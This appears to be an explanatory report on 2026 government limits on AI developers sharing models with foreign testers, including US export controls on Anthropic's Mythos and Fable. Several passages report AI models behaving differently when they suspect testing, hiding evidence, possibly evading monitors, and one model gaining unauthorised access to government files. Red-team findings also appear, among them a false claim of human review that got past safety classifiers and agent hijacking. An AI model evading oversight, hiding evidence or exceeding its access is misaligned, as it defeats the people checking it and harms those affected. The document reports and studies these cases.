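# Government limits on what AI developers may share with foreign regulators, testers and auditors

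## Foreign regulators, testers and auditors, and what developers show them

A government can use laws, orders or informal requests to keep AI developers from showing their models, or information about them, to foreign regulators, government laboratories and independent auditors who want to check them. These limits may forbid sharing or only delay it. The foreign checkers often want to see a model before customers can use it.

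Some of these limits are laws that require a company to get permission before it answers a foreign authority. Others are export controls, which forbid sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. States apply these controls mainly to weapons and to things with both military and civilian uses, and they punish people and companies that export without a licence.

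A developer's home government is the one whose laws mainly govern the company, usually because its headquarters are there. A foreign authority is another country's regulator, state testing body or court.

### Who asks

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and model access from developers and to fine them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a developer go through the developer's safety practices together, and to use its formal powers only if these fail. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the Office's safety unit has just over 40 people, most of them with technical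 backgrounds.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body within Britain's science ministry that evaluates AI models, has no such powers. If a developer declines to hand over a model, AISI cannot force it to. AISI's smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, though it is not a foreign body for American companies.

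Private auditors are organisations outside government that check a developer's models or claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that published information can never be enough for this work, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to trust the company's own statements. The best current practice is at the lowest level. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which they do not think anyone can do yet.

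The developer writes much of a private auditor's contract. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, that it offers them payment regardless of the result, and that it reviews and approves what they publish. The sample clauses treat even the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. Access has grown since then. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them training data, source code and talks with its engineers, as each needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is British, so a rule about foreigners can apply to a private contractor as easily as to a government office.

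### What a developer can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates the depth of an evaluator's access to a model from the information and time the evaluator is given. It describes depth using a scale common in the field. Black-box access means sending the model questions and reading its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and white-box access gives full access to them.

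The table lists the material, roughly from least to most sensitive. "Safeguards" here means the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests.

| Material | What a tester can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Published reports, such as the "system card" that a developer issues with a new model | Which dangers the developer looked for, and what it chose to report |
| Unpublished test results | Whether the public account leaves out failures, weak methods or conflicting runs |
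| Access to a released model | How the product behaves for ordinary customers, with its safeguards on |
| Access to an unreleased model (pre-release access) | Whether it has dangerous abilities, while the developer can still change or delay it |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer | Whether the model registers something, such as being under test, that its text leaves out |
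| Weights, the learned numbers that make up the model | Whatever running, retraining or dissecting a full copy can bring out, without the developer's help |
| Details of security measures | Where the filters against misuse, or the defences against theft, are weak |

When a public chatbot declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Developers therefore build "helpful-only" versions that answer any request, and they can also switch off the filters around a model. AISI was still testing OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled in late 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

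Activations have become more important because some models now recognise tests and behave better during them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the researchers deleted the passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions (hidden departures from its instructions) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Written reasoning does not always reveal this awareness. Anthropic examined activations in its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, while the model stated such a suspicion at a rate of only 0.8%. Apollo makes its money from evaluations and so has an interest in deeper access, but the Mythos figures come from Anthropic.

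Some questions cannot be answered by testing a finished model. OpenAI told METR, an American non-profit, about incidents in which its models had misbehaved inside the company, some of which involved attempts to hide evidence. METR (2026) welcomed this but worried that a later model might show fewer such incidents because it had become better at evading the monitors. METR thinks a tester cannot settle that in an ordinary pre-release evaluation and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

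Sharing the weights exposes a developer more than sharing anything else in the table, except perhaps the security details, because whoever holds a copy can run the model indefinitely and train its safeguards away. Testers seldom need a copy. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can study a model's internals through a remote interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can work on the developer's premises. Grey-box access still reveals a little, because a skilled analyst can work out a model's size and parts of its design from next-word probabilities. The order of the last two rows is debatable, but the security details come last because a description of the holes in a misuse filter, though it may fill only a few pages, would help someone bypass the filter.

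Lack of time limits what testers can do with what developers show them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators given one to three weeks often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design tests for the particular model or repeat the ones that failed. If a home government keeps a model from foreign testers for two weeks and the release date doesn't change, they may be unable to test it before release.

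### Why oversight crosses borders

The strongest models come from a few companies in two countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, though Google DeepMind runs its research from London. The best models with downloadable weights come from China. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, do about as well at hacking tasks as models without downloadable weights that came out four to seven months earlier.

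The bodies that want to check these models are much more spread out. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts organisations like AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Most of those countries have no leading developer, so an institute that checked only domestic models would miss the ones its citizens use and its government worries about. The EU has the same problem on a larger scale, and it wrote the AI Act to cover any general-purpose model on its market, wherever the developer is based.

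Harm can cross borders as well. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Australia had opened its own AI security centre earlier that year, but OpenAI, in San Francisco, would hold much of the evidence about why the model acted as it did.

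The table's order does not hold for downloadable models. A British or French tester can download the weights of a Chinese open model for free, study its activations and, with some retraining, remove its safeguards. But the tester still needs the developer to provide unpublished test results, records of internal incidents and access before release. Limits on model access therefore matter most for closed American models, while limits on sharing documents can matter for both American and Chinese developers.

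### The voluntary system

Until 2026 AISI's access to American models depended almost entirely on agreement. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister in 2023, recalls in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the institute began with a meeting that year at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. In November 2023 he announced the AI Safety Institute, since renamed, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

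The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute would test advanced models, do research and open channels for sharing information "on a voluntary basis". The institute would not be a regulator, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. The paper justifies the institute partly by the state of testing at the time, when most evaluations of advanced models happened inside the companies and nobody outside could verify the results. It also argues that only governments could test for some national-security dangers, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge.

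That second argument helps explain why developers took part. An institute with staff from the intelligence services could attack a company's safeguards using knowledge the company lacked, then tell it what had failed. OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary arrangements with both the British and the American institutes. The American one, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its agreements in 2024. NIST, the US standards agency that houses it, said the institute planned to give the two companies feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The British institute, AISI, also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

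The fullest public description of what changed hands dates from 12 September 2025, when the two companies each published an account. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company reported that it had given both institutes:

- several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", the filters that watch for attempts to get round a model's refusals
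- models at every degree of protection, down to completely unprotected ones
- the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests
- the live scores that its classifiers assigned, so that testers could see how close an attack had come

The testers found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the content could get a request past the classifiers. One of their attacks was so thorough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the vulnerability.

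OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar testing. From May 2025 AISI attacked the company's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it help that no real attacker would have: unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In the released version, CAISI found two flaws that, when combined with a way of tricking the AI itself, let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

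Companies choose what to put in such posts, and both had reason to present the partnership as a success, but the government side confirms the outline. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* acknowledges "non-public tooling and safeguard details" from both developers, and NIST (2025) credits the joint work with concrete security improvements. So the voluntary system reached some of the most sensitive material in the table, including security details. But neither company mentions handing over weights, and The New York Times found in May 2026 that AISI's researchers received no information about how the leading models are trained. Six months later, OpenAI promised private evaluators such information, among other things.

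The arrangement worked well for Britain at first. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that got it for safety testing. But AISI had no right to that access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Parliament would have to legislate to create one. An agreement with a developer also does not bind the developer's home government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days.

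## What counts as a government limit

A government limit is an act of a developer's home government that makes the developer share less information, or share information later, with a foreign authority or a private auditor abroad than it otherwise would. The act can be a statute, a letter or a phone call, as long as it changes what the developer shares or when.

A strict law may not count as a limit in a particular case. Suppose a government banned its developers from sending model weights to foreign laboratories. AISI has apparently tested models without receiving their weights, so the ban might not change what it receives. The ban would count as a limit only when it stopped a developer from sending weights it wanted to share.

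A government's motive doesn't matter either. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 model under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials were alarmed by another company's claim that it could get past a Mythos model's safeguards. They were worried about misuse, not foreign oversight, but their order also held up access that Anthropic had already offered to an EU agency.

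### From prohibition to discouragement

The strongest limit is a prohibition, which forbids the sharing outright. A licence or permission requirement forbids it until an official agrees. While an application is waiting, the effect can be much the same as a prohibition, because the official can stop the transfer by not answering. The June order took the form of export controls, under which a company may apply for a licence, yet Anthropic suspended the models for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By 26 June the government had let Anthropic release Mythos 5 again, but only to selected American companies and agencies.

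A request backed by the threat of disfavour creates no legal duty, but the developer complies because it expects trouble if it refuses. American developers had reason to expect trouble in 2026. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its new models, Axios reports, and the Commerce Department sent its letter after that failed. Earlier in the year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Semafor reported that the White House asked OpenAI, later in June, to limit its next model to users the government had approved. By then OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic after it refused.

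Informal discouragement is weaker still. An official tells a developer that the government would rather it didn't share something, but attaches no consequence. This is hard to tell from a veiled threat. *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, says that in spring 2026 White House officials "rejected" Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more companies and organisations. The story mentions security concerns but no legal power to reject the plan. Whether that was discouragement or something stronger depends on what the officials said in private and what Anthropic thought would happen if it went ahead.

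These forms are listed in order of legal force, which does not always match their practical effect. A company may comply immediately with a private government request but fight a statute in court for years.

### Other reasons for not sharing

Foreign authorities often lack material for reasons unrelated to the developer's government. The developer may choose not to share it. Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos from the public, and gave the model only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

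Trade secrecy is not a government limit, even though it has a basis in law, because the law protects a company's secrets from others and does not oblige the company to keep them. A developer can choose to show a secret design to a regulator in confidence. Contracts are not government limits either, though they also bind the auditor. An assessor who has signed OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement may be unable to pass a finding to a regulator in another country, but OpenAI could release the assessor from that agreement. Sometimes information goes unshared only because the foreign body hasn't asked for it.

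One way to separate these causes is by who can remove them. The developer can drop its own refusal, waive its trade secrets or amend its contracts, and the foreign body can send a request. Under a government limit, a developer that is willing to share still needs an official to lift the limit, or has to accept the consequences of sharing anyway.

The test is therefore whether the developer would have shared the material if its government had said nothing, then or earlier. Earlier signals count because a developer that has watched a competitor get into trouble may never offer to share. Developers also have an incentive to blame their governments. A company that would rather not show a regulator its model can say that it needs clearance, and the regulator will struggle to check. When a government limit is one of two causes, the government is responsible only for the loss or delay it added.

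The best evidence of a government limit comes from comparing what a developer did before and after its government acted. AISI's loss of access in September 2026 is an easy case, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been showing it unreleased models until the White House intervened.

### The European Commission, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

The Commission's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are much harder to classify, because the answer changes over the months.

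The European Commission received information about Anthropic's Mythos before it had access to any model. In April its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had received "certain information", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. He pointed out that Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, which obliges it to assess and reduce risks even from a service it might not offer in Europe. In May he told reporters that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company and that it was too early to speculate about access. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its new cybersecurity model, without being asked.

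There is no good case for calling the Commission's lack of access to Mythos up to mid-May a government limit. Anthropic was keeping the model from nearly everyone, the AI Office's power to demand access did not begin until August, and the Commission may not have asked for it. When a journalist asked Regnier whether it had, he avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Croatian news site tportal reported him as saying that the meetings had not yet included concrete talks on access (*Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*). He also gave no details when a reporter asked how the Commission would keep such a model secure, which a developer might reasonably want to know before sharing one.

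The situation changed at the end of the month, when Commission officials flew to San Francisco to ask for the model. The Miami Herald story quotes one unnamed person as saying that the EU would probably need approval from the US government, and another as saying that Anthropic was urgently working to widen access in Europe. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's position was that no foreign government could have the model without clearance from Washington. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, a Romanian article that draws on CNBC, reports that the US government at first opposed sharing Mythos with any foreign government because it wanted to keep its technological lead.

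If those accounts are right, the case meets the test, since Anthropic was willing to share and Washington prevented it. But the accounts rest mostly on unnamed sources, and none identifies a law that required approval in May, weeks before the export-control letter. AISI had been testing Mythos since April, so either the need for clearance arose later or it didn't apply to Britain.

In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The two sides then spent months arguing about the type and scope of that access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). One open question was what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos, as diena.lt's Lithuanian article *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* explained in June. This was an ordinary dispute over terms, and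 it might have delayed access even without American involvement.

The June order gave the US government control over foreign access, and the EU had to take its case to the White House, as The Next Web (2026) reported. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" following the US ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). This is clearly a government limit, because Anthropic made the offer before the order. ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer. Bloomberg reports that the US restrictions complicated the talks, but nobody has published enough about the negotiations to show how much of the delay the restrictions caused.

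OpenAI's dealings with the EU went more smoothly. The Commission had secured access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, according to DigitalToday, a Korean technology site, and AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA later received OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Both companies are American, so Washington evidently did not object to Europeans testing strong American models in general. This does not show that Anthropic was the obstacle, because the administration was in open dispute with Anthropic and regarded Mythos as unusually dangerous, and OpenAI may have cleared its offer with officials before making it.

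The EU's success was partial. Neither ENISA nor AISI got Mythos 5.1, the newest version in September. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also doesn't enforce the AI Act. In May Regnier had named the AI Office as a possible recipient of OpenAI's model, but for Mythos 5 he announced that ENISA was doing the testing.

### The instruction to CAISI

In June 2026, US officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its assessments of AI models while the government put a new executive order on AI into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, and the account here relies on Gizmodo's summary. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that many agencies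 were contributing to the president's AI agenda, a reply that did not deny the report.

As far as the public record shows, no official has published the instruction itself. The closest substitutes are two letters from members of Congress. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June asking that CAISI be allowed to publish as much as possible. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary in August why CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports". Both letters cite the press, so they show that legislators took the report seriously but don't independently confirm it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, says that the administration had stopped the reports and, citing two sources, that CAISI was still testing models. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*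 reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI and its partners continued to publish some work. On 23 July CAISI and AISI jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In October CAISI's private partner Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre and evaluated about 30 leading models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November the centre asked for public comments on a draft guide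 to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The output that continued was about methods and a Chinese model. This fits an instruction aimed mainly at findings about American models, but it would also fit a broader instruction that was loosely enforced.

The reported instruction isn't a government limit by the definition, because it binds a state tester, and developers can still show foreign authorities whatever they showed them before. The effect abroad can be similar, though, because a regulator in Brussels or Tokyo that relied on CAISI's reports has lost a source of independent findings. Britain is better placed than foreign authorities with no sharing arrangement, because AISI and CAISI have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer. The Kimi K3 work shows that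 they were still cooperating six weeks after the instruction.

Developers could fill some of the gap by publishing what CAISI tells them. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found but none that CAISI found. It takes this as a sign that AISI is better at finding weaknesses, though restrictions on CAISI's findings would produce the same pattern.

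The June executive order may eventually make this a full government limit. It calls for a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers, as Budd's letter describes. If a developer received classified findings about its own model, it could not lawfully share them with a foreign regulator that asked for all its test results.

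### Why the evidence is thin

The evidence for most of these cases comes from people who spoke anonymously. The report that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, for example, came from a person familiar with the matter. Officials make their requests in private, and a developer that depends on its government for licences and contracts has little to gain from describing them. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg on ENISA's access to Mythos, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

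The rules can also be secret. The administration did not publish the framework under which companies give it new models for review, and only the participating companies know the details. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objects that outsiders cannot judge the quality of the tests or find out who shaped them. In May the Commerce Department removed without explanation a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer.

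Foreign authorities are not much more forthcoming. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An institute that depends on goodwill also has reason not to embarrass the companies or the government that could cut it off.

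As a result, most known cases involve a leak or a complaint. If a developer quietly drops a plan to brief a foreign regulator after a call from an official, the decision may leave no trace. The strongest evidence is a signed order, such as the Commerce Department's June letter. The next strongest is an on-the-record statement from the body that did not get access, such as the Commission's on 1 July. That statement is more credible because the Commission had until then described its talks with Anthropic as productive.

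## Treating access to a model as an export

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 relied on export law, which deals with things that cross a border. A hosted model such as Mythos 5 stays on servers in the United States while people in other countries send it questions. Lawyers disagree about whether a company exports anything by answering those questions. If it does, the US government can use export law to bar foreign testers from using a hosted model at all.

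### How the law reaches a foreign tester

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations. A developer needs a licence only if it is exporting something the regulations cover and they require a licence for the particular destination, recipient or use.

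The regulations cover goods, software and "technology". The Act defines technology as "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. A drawing of a jet-engine part can be technology, and so can an engineer's explanation over the phone of how to make it.

Sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. The rules can still apply after the item leaves, because moving it from one foreign country to another is a re-export and passing it on within a foreign country is a transfer. If AISI received controlled American technology, it might need the US government's permission to share it with its French counterpart.

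An export can happen without anything crossing a border. Under the deemed export rule, a company that releases technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The rule matters for a British auditor visiting a developer's office in San Francisco, and for the developer's own foreign engineers. It does not apply to a tester who stays in London, where an export depends on whether the developer has sent something abroad.

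The deemed export rule depends heavily on the meaning of "release". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter, explains that BIS has usually used the word to mean handing over something that contains the technology, typically source code. The essay also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS took the view that a quick look at an item may not count as a release, and that being able to access a technology doesn't count unless the person learns something about it.

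Most licence requirements come from a list in which BIS gives each kind of sensitive item a classification number. Exporters use the number to check whether an item needs a licence for a given country. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a number for the weights of advanced models in its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, and BIS does not enforce it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration had exempted most of its emerging-technology controls from the deemed export rule because it worried about the effect on American businesses.

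BIS can bypass the list with an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named item now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule, and BIS does not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually by controlling dealings with specific customers. The chip designer Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

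### The June 2026 letters

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking requests. It released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

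Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign national anywhere, including through deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy that Bloomberg saw. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and, as Chatham House points out, people defending computer networks in partner countries. Heal Security's clause-by-clause summary, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, adds that it would last until BIS replaced or withdrew the letter.

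In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but gave no supporting facts. Anthropic learned of the more immediate worry verbally. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, the company wrote that it understood officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of one.

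Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreign users, a future order might cut off only them, and American customers would have less reason to object.

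The report that alarmed officials came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested on the same exploit task could do it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Amazon and the government both had the original report and could have repeated the test.

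On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, dropping the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The change gave more than 100 companies and institutions access to the model, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic described them as US organisations. Fable 5 remained under export controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A British citizen could therefore use Mythos 5 while working for a listed American company, but not while working for the British government unless the US government had listed that employer.

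Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government wider early access to future models and their safeguards.

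Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to widen foreign access to Mythos 5, but on 30 June it wrote that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

### AISI during the suspension

AISI had tested both models before release. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with that access, according to the official record in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). She said the models were unavailable worldwide and that Britain was in touch with the US government. She did not say whether AISI kept its access during the suspension, and no other source establishes this.

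Indirect evidence suggests that the letter did not exempt state testers. It applied to foreign organisations as well as foreign individuals, and nobody has reported an exemption. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the models had been "cut off for everyone in Britain" (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). Downing Street asked the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

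This evidence doesn't prove that AISI lost access. Narayan may have been thinking of businesses and the public, and Anthropic could have applied for a licence for AISI alone. But if AISI had kept its access, the minister in the Lords would have had a good reason to mention it, since peers were pressing her about Britain's dependence on American companies. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI was running tests on Mythos 5 on 28 July, so any gap in access lasted less than seven weeks.

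### Does answering a question release technology?

The Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters' questions about its legal authority, so the best case for the government comes mostly from outside lawyers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who thinks the legal basis is at least plausible, starts with a model's replies. One that helps someone carry out a cyberattack may be information necessary to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations cover. If so, the reply is technology, and a company that sends it to a user abroad has exported it. This argument avoids the dispute over release because the user plainly receives the reply.

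The government could also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If distillation can reproduce much of what a model does, the government can argue that giving access to the model amounts to slowly transferring it.

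BIS's past advisory opinions are the main problem with these arguments. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on cloud software, which customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. BIS consistently held that such remote access is not an export as long as no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still has them on its website. A model on Anthropic's servers works in much the same way, because users see its answers but never its weights or code.

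In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Critics of the June letter see the bill as evidence that Commerce currently lacks this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one. The comparison works best for foreign users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad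 is still an export of software. However, a user in London receives only Mythos 5's replies, not the model itself.

For ordinary replies, the critics have the better argument. A French translation of a contract doesn't become controlled technology because Mythos 5 wrote it. Rozenshtein's argument is much stronger for dangerous replies, but it would normally justify controlling only those replies. To ban all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous replies from the rest. So the legal question depends heavily on how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts have weakened its case for a total ban.

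### Can the model itself be the controlled item?

Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves, not only for dangerous replies. Mayer Brown believes that, if the letter did so, Commerce has for the first time treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have meant anything like Fable 5.

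A second difficulty is that the definition covers only technology necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Lutnick did not name that item. Hacking tools are the obvious candidate, given the concern about cyberattacks, but a general-purpose model can also write essays and plan holidays, so it is hard to describe the whole model as information necessary for hacking.

Model weights fit export law more easily than customers' access to a model does. Rozenshtein calls weights the actual technology item, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. But a control on weights would not reach Anthropic's customers, who never receive them. It would reach foreign employees who work with the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that this could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at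 Berkeley, says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that customers abroad get access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. Export law developed to control possession, and the June letter stretched it to cover access.

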